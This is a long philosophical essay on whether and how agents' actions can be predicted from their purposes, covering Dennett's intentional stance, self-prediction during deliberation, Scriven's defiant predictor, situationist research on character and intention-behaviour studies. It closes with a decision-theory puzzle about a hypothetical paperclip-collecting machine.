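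Jerry Fodor and Dennett disagreed about whether the pattern has to match something in the brain. Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures corresponding to them, partly hidden by noise. Dennett replied that an orderly pattern need not come from an orderly process. He started with black dots scattered loosely around five centres, then repeatedly placed a narrow window, three dots high, at random on the grid and gave all the dots in it the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no step was an instruction to draw a bar. Similarly, a brain might produce behaviour that fits a set of beliefs and desires without storing each of them separately.

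This makes purposes less definite than Fodor wanted. Dennett imagined two people, again called Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently. They usually agree, and over the years their predictions are equally good, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett argued that even if she does, this need not show that Brown had described her real beliefs and desires, because Jones may have predicted better on other occasions. There may be no further fact about which of them was right.

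If so, a physical predictor that ignored Ella's purposes would not be missing one definite set of them. It would also know what she was going to do, a question Brown and Jones could not settle. Dennett called his position "mild realism" and left others to decide whether it was realism at all. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although we can hardly manage without talking about them.

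In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), Stich doubts that being predictable from the intentional stance is enough for moral responsibility. Dennett had conceded that we would change our minds about some "people" if we discovered that they were organic puppets under Martian remote control. Stich asks why we should, if having beliefs is only a matter of being predictable from that stance, since the puppets would be as predictable as ever. He concludes that when we hold someone responsible, we assume something about what goes on inside her head.

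### Could the Martian work it out from physics?

The Martian could probably discover the pattern for itself. It could repeat its calculation with the stockbroker using his other hand, a different telephone, or a different broker in his place, and find that the market responded the same way each time. After enough of these trials, it would have a class of physical events that we would call orders for 500 shares of General Motors. It could discover what the caller wanted in a similar way, by closing one shop after another in its calculation and seeing where he went.

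The Martian's original forecast covered only what was actually going to happen, so the Martian could not have learned any of this from it. To learn which details could have been different without changing the outcome, the Martian has to consider cases that never occur. Similarly, someone could memorise all 900 dots of a grid and never notice the squares they form. The dots contain all the information needed to find the squares, so the squares are not an extra fact.

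Dennett's argument therefore shows that a being could predict every particle without knowing what anyone was trying to do, but not that physics leaves anything out. The Martian could work out what people were trying to do by calculating further, though it could never be sure it had finished. Mathematicians have proved that no computer program can find the shortest description of every series, so there might always be a simpler pattern the Martian had missed.

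### Predictable mistakes

When we take the intentional stance, we start by assuming that an agent is rational, but we also predict people who are being irrational. Stich describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. He also describes a man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, stares at a bar by the checkout, then buys it and eats it. Stich argues that a theory about ideally rational agents cannot describe either person, because such an agent would make no mistakes in arithmetic and would presumably leave the chocolate alone.

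Dennett had partly anticipated this. He wrote that when someone seems to act irrationally, we first look for a fact she may not have known or a goal we had not considered. If her behaviour still makes no sense, we gradually stop assuming she is rational and rely on what we have learned about how she responds, which is a kind of design stance. He gave the example of an asylum attendant managing a patient who obsessively resists every suggestion.

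That may describe the attendant, but it does not fit the lemonade stand, where we still talk about what the boy believes and wants. Dennett's other answer, which Stich quotes from a later paper, fits better. He granted that people learn many generalisations about human weaknesses from experience, but insisted that they add these to a basic framework of rationality. For example, a teacher who knows that a pupil forgets to carry can predict that he will wrongly give 32 as the sum of 27 and 15. To do so, she must still assume that he understands the question, wants to answer it and will add each column correctly.

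Dennett also argued that natural selection would have made us broadly rational, because false beliefs get animals killed. Stich replied that some false beliefs help animals survive. For example, an animal that falls ill after one meal may be better off treating all similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is harmless.

In his own account, we predict other people by comparing them with ourselves rather than with an ideal. We imagine what we would think and do in their position. This explains why the boy's mistake does not puzzle us, since we have all made similar ones. It also explains why very strange behaviour leaves us unsure what the person believes.

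But we can predict that White will capture the rook even if White is a computer with nothing like our weaknesses, and Dennett's method seems more natural there. Stich's works better for predicting a jealous friend. The two methods can also give different predictions about the same person. The administrator may expect the doctor to alter the record if he imagines himself in her place, because he would alter it, but he may expect her to refuse if he asks what a doctor ought to want. Her colleague doesn't have to choose between these methods, because he has had ten years to learn what she actually wants.

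## Can an agent's decision be predicted while it is still deciding?

The colleague made his forecast before the administrator had asked for anything. Suppose the administrator has now asked, and the doctor has gone home to think it over. Her colleague can still predict what she will do, but some philosophers have argued that the doctor herself cannot while she is deciding. Others have argued that even her colleague would fail if she wanted to prove him wrong and could work out what he expected.

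### Losing a match and throwing it

A tennis player may conclude that she will lose tomorrow's match because her opponent is better, or she may decide to lose it to save her strength for a more important one. Either way, she expects to lose. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026, draft dated 20 April) uses this contrast to distinguish the question of whether she will lose from the question of whether to lose. Anyone can ask the first question about any player and answer it from evidence, but only she can settle the second, by weighing what counts for and against losing.

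Elizabeth Anscombe had made a similar point in the 1950s by comparing someone who says she is going to be sick with someone who says she is going for a walk. The first is predicting from her symptoms, while the second has made up her mind. Stuart Hampshire described prediction and decision as two ways of forming a view of one's own future. He and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that a man who is certain from evidence alone of what he will do must regard the action as not fully under his control.

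Predicting a decision also differs from making it. In one of Hieronymi's examples, neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him that they will make him go for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them, but his belief does not make him walk. For him to walk intentionally, the scientists have to make him decide to walk. He will then decide for a reason such as the fresh air, not because the evidence shows that he will go.

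One popular explanation, derived from Kant, is that people think about themselves from two standpoints. From the theoretical standpoint, the doctor is part of nature and her refusal is an event someone could predict from its causes. From the practical standpoint, she is making a choice and has to regard it as open. The modern version drops Kant's idea of a self outside time and claims only that nobody can combine the two standpoints. The doctor would then have to set aside any forecast of her choice while making it and could not be certain what she would choose.

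### Levi's bet

Isaac Levi reached a similar conclusion from the theory of rational choice. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he argued that an agent who is choosing between options should not assign a probability to taking any of them. He assumed that we can measure how strongly someone believes something by the highest price she would pay for a bet on it.

Suppose the doctor prefers refusing to complying, and somebody offers her a ticket that pays £100 if she refuses. At any price below £100, she does best to buy the ticket and refuse. If it costs £99, for example, she ends up £1 better off than if she refuses without it. By Levi's measure, she is therefore certain that she will refuse. She then no longer regards complying as a serious possibility, which leaves her with only one option. Principles of rational choice are meant for rejecting some of an agent's options, so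 she would have no use for them. Levi wanted to keep those principles useful, so he denied that an agent can assign probabilities to her own options while she is deciding between them.

The argument's weak point is its use of the ticket's price to measure belief. A swimmer might pay £99 for a ticket that pays £100 if she makes a false start. Her willingness to pay shows that she can make a false start whenever she likes, but not whether she already expected to make one when someone offered her the ticket. Levi himself said that such a price does not reveal a degree of belief. He also conceded that a deliberating agent could assign probabilities to her own choices without contradicting herself, but objected that they would be useless to her.

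Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* objects that we do make such judgements. Someone choosing a wine for dinner can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that she is very unlikely to drink a shot of petrol. A ban on these probabilities would also rule out probabilities for events that depend on the choice. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not say how likely he is to choose Iraq, he may not say how likely she is to worry either.

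Such probabilities can also be useful. A woman who is still choosing between jobs in two cities may have to decide today whether to renew her lease, and it matters how likely she is to move. Levi could reply that, while she thinks about the lease, she is not deliberating about the job. That reply would save his thesis but limit it to the options an agent is weighing at that moment.

*Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) replies that Hájek overlooked the most plausible version of the view, and so missed a puzzle about how deliberating agents should treat evidence of what they are likely to do. It would be absurd for the doctor to reason that she will probably falsify the record and therefore should. The decision theorist James Joyce, whom *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes on this point, agreed that such reasoning is always fallacious, but he saw no need to ban agents from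 assigning probabilities to their own acts. When we calculate the expected value of an act, we weight each possible result by how likely it is if we do the act, so the probability that we will do it doesn't affect the calculation.

### Being certain of one's own choice

Hieronymi thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on unhappy cases, such as Professor Procrastinate, who agrees that he ought to write a review and predicts that he won't. She starts from happy ones. A woman may be certain she will marry her partner for the same reasons her best friend is certain of it. Both know what she cares about and what she will find convincing. Her certainty doesn't stop her from deciding to marry him, and it would be unreasonable of her not to decide. Sometimes a person's confidence about what she will do is even one of her reasons for doing it. Someone thinking of becoming a whistle-blower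 may go ahead partly because she is sure her resolve will hold.

According to Hieronymi, the standpoint view confuses a future that is certain with one that our efforts cannot change. Our eventual death is both, so it makes no sense to decide whether to die some day, and we should plan around it. Suppose instead that someone has a genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of becoming fatal, and that nothing she does will change this. The outcome is uncertain, yet she still has nothing to decide. In the marriage case, the woman is certain that the marriage will happen, but it will happen only because she decides on it, so it would be a mistake to wait for it as she might wait for an eclipse.

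One objection is that someone who is deciding must think of two possible futures, and so cannot be certain of either. Hieronymi grants that the question of whether to marry has two possible answers, but so does the question of whether twice two is four, and we can settle that without seriously imagining that it isn't.

A stronger objection concerns where the woman's certainty comes from. If she predicts her choice on the same grounds as her friend does, she has to consider the facts she will find convincing. But if they convince her, she has decided. Her certainty then results from the decision, so she was never certain while still deciding.

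Hieronymi answers with a case in which the certainty comes from somebody else. A woman's best friend is confident that she will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend's judgement and admits she knows she will adopt. But the decision is complicated and momentous, and she has not made it because she does not yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to. Hieronymi thinks the woman can decide with her friend's prediction in mind, which the objection rules out. As she gradually comes to see the reasons for adopting, she will become more confident that her friend knows her well.

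An opponent could say that anyone who admits "I know I will" has already decided and is only slow to acknowledge it. This objection is harder to make against Hieronymi's other example. A man pays neuroscientists to make sure that he decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning he decides to stay on the couch, though he remains confident that the scientists will change his mind. At 7:30 he thinks he may as well go. While he was predicting that he would walk, he cannot already have decided to, because he had just decided to stay.

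Both cases are imaginary, and a reader may not share Hieronymi's sense that the people in them stay confident throughout. But one counterexample is enough to refute the thesis that nobody can be certain of a choice while still making it, and the woman with the trusted friend is a believable one. She learns from her friend what she will do but not the reasons for doing it, so she still has some thinking to do.

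### When the forecast is unwelcome

In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), the philosopher Stephen White also argues against a blanket ban on using such predictions when we deliberate, though he thinks there are limits. In an example that Hieronymi discusses, Pierre has learned a friend's embarrassing secret and knows he is bad at keeping secrets. He reasons that he will let it out sooner or later, so he may as well do so now and impress the popular crowd. In another version, he tells it now because he expects that he would otherwise blurt it out when it would harm his friend far more.

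Both versions of Pierre rely on the same prediction, but only the man who wants to impress people seems to be reasoning badly. White's explanation is that we should not use our own expected wrongdoing to gain something we would have to give up if we were better people. Hieronymi similarly says that when Pierre plans around his weakness, he should still be guided by the reasons he would want to act on if he could rely on himself. On both accounts, the prediction itself is not the mistake. Professor Procrastinate may likewise rely on his prediction and decline the review, so that the editor can ask somebody else.

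### Scriven's defiant agent

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered people who mind being predictable, unlike anyone discussed so far. He began with forecasts that defeat themselves. For example, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects him to have another serious accident, so he drives more carefully. The agent did not need to announce his forecast, because the driver could infer it.

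Someone who wants to be unpredictable can let a random device choose for him, which leaves a predictor one chance in *n* of guessing correctly among *n* options. Scriven thought the person could often do better by working out what the predictor expects and then doing something else. He called a person "contrapredictive" if surprising the predictor is worth more to him than the largest difference in value between his options. Suppose a man values one dinner at 10 and another at 4, and values surprising his wife at 8. If she predicts the better dinner, he gets 10 by eating it and 12 by eating the other. If she predicts the worse one, he gets 4 by eating it and 18 by eating the other, so he defies her prediction in both cases.

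Scriven then imagined that the predictor and the defiant agent have the same information, and that the agent has time to work out whatever follows from it before he must choose. His proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the information implies, correctly, that the agent will choose option *a*.
2. The agent has the same information, so he can work out that the predictor expects *a*.
3. He wants to defy the prediction and is able to, so he chooses something else.
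4. The prediction is therefore false, which contradicts the supposition.

So the information implies either a false prediction or none. If the argument works, keeping the forecast secret does not help the predictor, since the agent can reconstruct it. Scriven concluded that psychologists will never know enough to predict everything other psychologists do. He added that God could know what we will do only by preventing us from knowing what he knows, or by taking away our capacity to want to defy him.

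Scriven accepted that many people are predictable even when they know the forecast, because they don't want to defy it. If the colleague tells the doctor that he expects her to refuse, she will still refuse, because she cares more about the record than about surprising him. A forecast based on an agent's purpose can therefore remain correct after the agent hears it, if the purpose matters enough to her.

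### Can both of them finish?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson pointed out that Scriven's proof assumes, without saying so, that both the predictor and the agent have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor's failure is interesting only if he has had time to finish his, but the agent also needs time to duplicate it.

To see why they might not, suppose the predictor can do *p* steps of calculation and the agent can do *d* steps before he has to choose. The predictor has to work through everything the agent will calculate, so he needs more steps than the agent. The agent has to work through everything the predictor will calculate, so he needs more steps than the predictor. Both can finish only if

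*p* > *d* and *d* > *p*,

which is impossible. If the predictor has more steps, he foresees the choice while the agent is still calculating. If the agent has more, the predictor has no forecast when the time comes and can only guess. Lewis and Richardson did not claim that the requirements are always as simple as this, but they saw no reason to believe that any two amounts would allow both to finish.

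They granted that for every predictor there could be an agent with enough computing power to escape that predictor, and that for every agent there could be a predictor with enough computing power to foresee that agent's choice. It does not follow that some agent could escape every predictor. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

Scriven might instead give the agent unlimited time, so that he need not choose until he has finished calculating. Lewis and Richardson replied that the predictor should then have unlimited time too. Either both could finish or both would calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

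### A lamp that defies every announcement

The reply works only if the agent has to calculate the forecast for himself. If the predictor must announce it, the agent need not calculate anything. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, illustrated this with a box that has a red light and a green one. We can think of it as a lamp with two buttons for entering a forecast. If someone presses "green", it shows red, and if someone presses "red", it shows green. Writing *f*(*x*) for the colour that the lamp shows after a forecast of *x*, we have

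*f*(green) = red and *f*(red) = green.

An announced forecast is correct only if *f*(*x*) = *x*, and neither colour meets this condition. A faster computer would not help, because the lamp does not show a colour until somebody presses a button.

Suppose that an engineer who knows the wiring writes her forecast on paper and puts it in her pocket. When someone else is about to press "green", she writes "red", and she is right every time. She could also press "green" herself while expecting red. She can predict what the lamp will do, but any forecast she enters by pressing a button will be false.

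The lamp's wiring determines everything it does, yet the lamp defies every forecast entered, so defying predictions does not prove free will. Scriven had offered to demonstrate his own "free will" by having someone repeatedly predict whether he would turn his head left or right, and turning it the other way each time. In each round, someone who was only guessing would have an even chance of making the same prediction as someone who knew everything. The chance of never doing so in ten rounds is only 1 in 1,024, so Scriven would almost certainly have defied at least one prediction that an all-knowing predictor would have made. The lamp would pass this test too. This would not have surprised Scriven, who used "free will" only to mean the ability to defy predictions and said that it was simple to program a computer to do this.

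Not every announced forecast defeats itself. Scriven discussed Herbert Simon's proof that a pollster can sometimes publish a correct forecast even though it changes how people vote. Suppose 60 per cent of voters would support a candidate if there were no poll, and that for every percentage point by which her published share exceeds 50, she loses 0.2 points. If the pollster publishes a share of *x* per cent, she gets

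60 − 0.2(*x* − 50) per cent.

This equals *x* when *x* is about 58.3, so the pollster can publish that figure and be right. But the method can fail if voters' response jumps at a particular figure. Suppose 55 per cent support her, but 10 per cent of all voters will desert her if a poll shows her winning. She then gets 45 per cent if the pollster publishes any figure above 50, and 55 per cent if he publishes 50 or less. He cannot publish a correct figure, just as nobody can enter a correct forecast into the lamp.

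### Ismael on predicting from inside the world

Laplace's intelligence knows the laws and the state of everything, so if determinism is true, it should be able to predict the lamp. But if it has to announce its prediction, the lamp will do the opposite. Ismael concluded that determinism does not imply that such an intelligence could exist inside the world. The laws fix the future only given the complete state of the world, and no matter how many facts a predictor collects, something else could still interfere. Relativity limits prediction further, because some influences on the lamp, like the starlight that kept a woman outdoors, may arrive too late for any predictor to take into account.

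That explains why determinism does not guarantee a perfect predictor, but the engineer did not need to know anything about distant stars to predict the lamp. Ismael's account of interference explains her difficulty better. Interference occurs when an announced forecast becomes one of the causes of the event it predicts. To calculate which colour the lamp will show, the engineer must first know what she will announce, but whenever she changes the announcement to fit her calculation, she also changes the colour. Interference is negligible for tide forecasts but can be severe when people hear forecasts about themselves.

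Interference can also make forecasts come true. If we rewire the lamp to show whatever colour anyone enters, *f*(*x*) = *x* for both colours and no announced forecast can be wrong. Ismael thought that a person making a decision is in much the same position. Concluding that she will decide something is enough to decide it, so she can go by her preferences instead of evidence. Ismael used this to explain Anscombe's contrast between deciding to go for a walk, which helps bring about the walk, and concluding that one is going to be sick, which does not bring on the sickness. A decision does not always strongly influence what happens, and Ismael admitted that her decisions about when to get up or how much to exercise often fail.

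In an earlier book chapter, *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) asked readers to imagine adopting a policy of defying any prediction they hear. In the later paper she suggested that this ability has a good claim to be the sense in which we are free. The lamp shows that there must be more to freedom than this, since it can only defy predictions. A person can hear a forecast, consider it, and then fulfil it or not.

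Ismael also thought that people cannot have stable beliefs about their own future until they have chosen. The woman who trusts her friend's prediction seems to be an exception. She could still decide against the adoption, even just to prove her friend wrong, but she is confident that she won't. Similarly, the doctor could falsify the record just to surprise her colleague, but neither of them expects her to.

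## How well do character and intention predict what people do?

Hume and Hobart assumed that people usually act in character, and so does the colleague who expects the honest doctor to refuse. Psychologists have been testing this assumption since the 1920s, and have found that how honestly someone behaves in one situation tells us surprisingly little about how honestly she will behave in a different one.

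### Honest in one test, dishonest in the next

For their classic *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when the children thought nobody would find out. For example, the children marked their own test papers or reported their own scores in athletic contests. Those who cheated in one test were only somewhat more likely to cheat in the others, but if honesty were a single trait, they should have cheated in those too. The average correlation between one kind of test and another was about 0.23, where 0 would mean that the first result didn't help predict the second and 1 that it predicted the second perfectly.

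Suppose half the children act honestly in each of two situations, and the correlation between their behaviour in the two is 0.2. A child who was honest in the first then has a 60 per cent chance of being honest in the second, compared with 40 per cent for a child who was dishonest in the first.

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed many findings on how well personality traits predict behaviour. He concluded that measures of a trait rarely correlate above about 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation, which means that the trait rarely accounts for more than about 9 per cent of the variation in their behaviour. Five years later, he complained that many readers had misunderstood him as showing that situations control what people do and that individual differences hardly matter (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral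 Character*, 2016).

### Dimes and electric shocks

In the late 1990s, Gilbert Harman and John Doris used such research against Aristotelian theories of ethics. They argued that if most people had virtues such as compassion, experiments would find most people acting compassionately in very different situations. Experiments do not find this, so they concluded that most people lack those virtues.

*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) begins with an experiment on people leaving a phone booth in a shopping plaza. The experimenters had left a dime in the coin return for some callers, and a woman dropped a folder of papers in each caller's path. Of the 16 people who found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with 1 of the 25 who did not. Someone who knew only who had found a dime could have correctly predicted whether 38 of the 41 callers would help.

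Nobody measured the callers' characters, and each caller faced only one situation, so we can't tell from the experiment whether kinder callers helped more often. But the results limit how much their characters could have mattered. If the two groups were alike at the start, at least four callers in five would have helped if they had found a dime but not otherwise. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 41 people, and the Encyclopedia notes that the study has had replication problems. Other experiments on mood and helping do show a similar pattern, however.

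Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are relevant to prediction because he also asked people to predict the results. An experimenter told each participant to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. When Milgram described the set-up to other people, none of them said they would go beyond 300 volts themselves, and they expected at most 1 or 2 per cent of participants to reach the maximum of 450 volts. In one standard version of the experiment, 65 per cent reached it.

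These forecasters assumed that ordinary decency would make people stop. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver have argued that participants in such experiments are confused and afraid of embarrassment, and that people underestimate how strongly this fear affects them. Others suggest that obedience outweighed compassion. If so, the forecasters were wrong because they overlooked some of what the participants wanted, and someone who took it into account could still predict the participants' actions from their purposes. The honest doctor's colleague could make the same mistake, since he may never have seen her refuse a superior who was in front of her and insisting.

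Doris concluded that the best prediction is usually that a person will act much as most others would in the same situation. Hume's prisoner can accept this, because he knows nothing about his gaoler personally and relies on how gaolers generally behave. It is a bigger problem for the colleague, who thinks he knows something about this doctor that would not be true of every doctor.

Doris did allow for "local" traits. For example, a person may reliably help pick up dropped papers when she has just found a dime, and reliably fail to help when she has not. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his later book objects that he left it unclear what counts as one situation. This is a serious problem for forecasters, because they have to know in advance whether a new situation is similar enough to the old ones.

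Harman also argued that ordinary judgements of character are unjustified, because people habitually overlook the influence of situations. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, replies that there are good reasons to doubt that the errors psychologists produce in experiments are common in everyday life. Field evidence can also differ from laboratory evidence. In one laboratory study, 70 per cent of participants who were alone tried to help a woman they heard fall, but only 7 per cent did so when a stranger beside them ignored her. Philpot and colleagues, however, examined 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about 91 per cent of them. On average, fewer than 4 of about 16 bystanders stepped in. We could therefore predict with some confidence that somebody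 would help, but not who.

### What averaging can and cannot rescue

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, just as a single sum is a poor measure of ability in arithmetic. When he averaged people's behaviour over many days, correlations that had been low became high.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how reliable a test becomes when they add questions to it, explains why. If any two single acts correlate at *r*, then the average of *k* acts correlates with the average of another *k* acts of the same sort at

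r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If single acts correlate at 0.2, averages over 25 acts correlate at

(25 × 0.2) / (1 + 24 × 0.2) = 5 / 5.8 ≈ 0.86.

Chance influences on a single act, such as a bad mood or an easy opportunity, largely cancel out over 25 acts. So if we rank children by how often they cheated this year, we can expect much the same ranking next year, even though we can't say what most of them will do on a particular day. This is enough for an employer who is choosing between two cashiers and cares about how much money goes missing over several years.

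Knowing someone's character helps much less in predicting a single act. Suppose that each child has a fixed chance of acting honestly each time, and that these chances vary enough between children to make single acts correlate at 0.2. (I use a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, which is symmetrical around one half.) Someone who knew one earlier act by each child would predict the next correctly 60 per cent of the time. Knowing every child's exact chance would raise this only to about 69 per cent, because most children are neither very honest nor very dishonest.

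Some individuals are much easier to predict. On the same assumptions, a child who has been honest on all 25 of the occasions we have observed has a chance of

(2 + 25) / (4 + 25) ≈ 93 per cent

of being honest on the next. A weak correlation across a population is therefore compatible with confident forecasts about a few of its members. This supports one common reply to Harman and Doris, that virtue is rare, as Aristotle himself thought. The doctor may be one of the few, and her colleague's ten years with her would be good evidence of it.

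But the calculation assumes that the next occasion is like the previous 25. Doris pointed out that we see even the people closest to us on a limited number and range of occasions. If the doctor has never lost anything by being honest, her spotless record is little evidence of what she will do when she might lose her job for it, and averaging in more records of the same easy kind would not help her colleague predict that.

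### Consistent by whose standards?

Mischel later studied how a person's behaviour changes with the situation. At a summer camp, he and his colleagues recorded what children did when a peer teased them, when a peer approached them and when an adult warned them. A child might be aggressive in one of these situations and not in another, but the pattern was characteristic of that child. To predict when the child's behaviour would change, a forecaster had to know this pattern and not just how aggressive the child was on average.

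Mischel explained these patterns by what a person expects, values and plans, and by how she interprets what is happening. A man may react the same way at the office and the bowling alley because he feels criticised in both. The psychologist John Johnson complained that this theory only relabels common-sense ideas about beliefs and desires. That may be a weakness in a scientific theory of personality, but it also suggests the colleague is looking for the right kind of information.

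In *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, Rachana Kamtekar described character as a person's whole set of motivations, including her beliefs and ultimate goals, rather than a collection of separate traits. Conduct that looks inconsistent may make sense given those goals. For example, a boy who copies answers but never takes the coins might care about his marks and not about money. Hartshorne and May would have counted him as inconsistent, but someone who knew what he wanted could have predicted both results. However, we can invent a goal afterwards to fit almost any record, so a forecaster has to identify the goal before seeing what the boy does.

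### From intending to doing

Psychologists have compared what people say they intend with what they later do. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had strengthened participants' intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 of a standard deviation, a unit based on how widely people differ from one another, and behaviour rose by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated groups had a stronger intention to act than about 75 per cent of people in the comparison groups, but exceeded only about 64 per cent of them in behaviour.

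Even this may overstate what the intentions achieved. Conner and Norman (2025) note in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* that Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 studies in which the treatment hardly changed intentions. Behaviour still changed by 0.20, so treatments must partly work in other ways, perhaps by making people more confident. But the treatments that changed intentions most also tended to change behaviour most, which is some evidence that intentions affect behaviour.

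Most other studies measure an intention and then check later behaviour. Conner and Norman put the average correlation between the two at 0.42 across 465 studies. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a similar average, 0.41, for exercise alone, across 92 studies with 47,548 participants. McDermott (2016) cites an older estimate of 0.53. These figures are higher than Mischel's 0.3, but they still leave most of the variation in behaviour unexplained. *Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis in which 46 per cent of people who intended to be physically active did not follow through.

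A forecaster may also do fairly well by ignoring intentions and assuming that people will carry on as before. In the 239 studies that took past behaviour into account, the correlation between intention and behaviour fell to 0.22. The rest of the original correlation may still reflect people's purposes. The former drinker's past refusals came from his resolution, so anyone who predicts from those refusals indirectly relies on it.

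Jekauc and colleagues add that correlations across a group need not hold for any one member of it. People with stronger intentions may exercise more than other people, while one woman exercises every Monday out of habit, however keen she feels. In one study they cite, about half of the variation in intentions to be active, and more than three quarters of the variation in daily activity, occurred within individuals rather than between them. The colleague has to predict one doctor, so ten years of watching her may help him more than a correlation from 465 studies.

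### Which intentions can a forecaster rely on?

The most consistent finding is that intentions predict behaviour better if they last. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation with behaviour was 0.60 for people with relatively stable intentions and 0.27 for those with relatively unstable ones. In a review of research on physical activity, stability made a significant difference in 10 of 13 tests. This is partly to be expected, since an abandoned intention cannot guide behaviour. To use the finding, a forecaster needs to know beforehand which intentions will last.

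Intentions tend to predict behaviour better when people feel certain of them, regard the action as morally required, expect to regret not doing it, or see it as part of who they are. They also predict better when people give the goal priority or when it conflicts less with their other goals. In a study of protective behaviour during the Covid-19 pandemic, strong intentions predicted changes in behaviour better than weak ones, but only because they were more stable, had higher priority and conflicted less with other intentions.

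How well intentions predict behaviour also depends on circumstances. Webb and Sheeran found that changing people's intentions had more effect on their behaviour when they had control over it, and less when the behaviour was the kind that easily becomes a habit. Intentions also predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because they have less time and money to act on their intentions.

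Some of the gap between intention and action comes from poor measurement. If researchers ask whether someone intends to exercise regularly over the next six months and then count her minutes of exercise last week, they are comparing two different things. Jekauc and colleagues recommend asking about the same action, place and time that researchers will observe, such as whether she intends to attend Friday's fitness class. Better matching does not remove the gap. In *Positive associations between day-level physical activity and healthy eating*, a small diary study of people on a health course, participants fell short of the previous day's intentions on 59 per cent of days for physical activity and 66 per cent for eating.

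### Would a governing purpose do better than honesty?

Comparing 0.42 for intentions with 0.2 or 0.3 for traits is not a fair test of whether purposes predict better, because researchers usually ask about an intention to do the same action they later measure, while a trait such as honesty covers many kinds of action. A governing purpose is also broader than most of the intentions in these studies. Conner and Norman distinguish an intention to get fit from an intention to exercise five times a week, and their figures concern the second kind.

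There is still reason to expect a governing purpose to predict behavior well. By definition it lasts and settles many particular choices, and people often give such purposes priority and treat them as part of who they are. Intentions predict behavior better when they have these features. As Bratman's theory of commitment suggests, someone with a governing purpose may also arrange her life around it. In Doris's example, a married person's spouse is away, and a colleague with whom she has long flirted invites her to dinner. He thought that someone who values fidelity should decline, because she may not be able to rely on her values once she has been drinking. If she has made fidelity a governing purpose, she may never face the situation in which she would have acted against it. Hartshorne and May could not have observed this in the children they studied, because the researchers chose the temptations.

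The evidence does not settle whether people's conduct is better predicted by how honest they generally are or by whether they have resolved never to do certain dishonest things. To find out, researchers would have to measure both in the same people and compare how well each predicts their conduct under various temptations. None of the meta-analyses of intentions includes this comparison. They mostly cover exercise, diet and other health behaviour, where people struggle with tiredness or habit but rarely with a superior telling them to do the opposite.

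## How much does knowing an agent's goal reveal about its next action?

Even if researchers could identify someone's governing purpose exactly, and she always acted rationally, they still could not always predict what she would do next. Her purpose may leave several options equally good, or it may determine what she should do only in combination with skills and beliefs that they lack.

### Ties and rival analyses

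The philosopher Nicholas Rescher accepted that rational agents must be largely predictable, even if they have free will. In *Predictive incapacity and rational decision* (1995) he described two kinds of exception. In the first, an agent has too little information for her reasons to favour one option. For example, a walker who wants to reach the next village and comes to an unmarked fork has no more reason to go left than right.

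Ties also arise when an agent knows everything she needs to know. Suppose a woman wants to walk by a shortest route to a restaurant five blocks east and five blocks north of her. In a city with a regular grid, she can take the ten blocks in any order, so the number of shortest routes is

10! / (5! × 5!) = 252.

Half of the 252 shortest routes to the restaurant begin by going east and half by going north. Her goal of getting there quickly rules out setting off west or south, but it doesn't determine whether she goes east or north first. A friend who knows her goal can be almost certain where she will end up, but if she picks a route at random, he has only a 1 in 252 chance of naming it. He may do better if he knows that she likes to walk past a certain bookshop, but that is a separate fact about her, not part of her goal.

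Rescher's second exception is a choice in which equally convincing analyses support different actions. In one of his examples, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to confess. One analysis supports confessing, because each prisoner will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Another supports staying silent, because two equally rational prisoners will reach the same decision, and both will get shorter sentences if they both stay silent than if they both confess. We may know that both prisoners care only about the length of their own sentences and still not know what they will do.

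Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) describes an imaginary superintelligent machine, Sia, with an even simpler goal, which is to have paperclips and nothing else. People who have analysed Sia's program, and whose predictions are never wrong, have already given it 100 paperclips if they predicted it would hand one back, and none if they predicted it would not. Sia does not know which they predicted. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends handing one back, because agents that do so end up with 99 paperclips and agents that do not end up with none. Causal decision theory recommends handing none back, because the prediction has already been made and handing one back can only leave Sia with one fewer.

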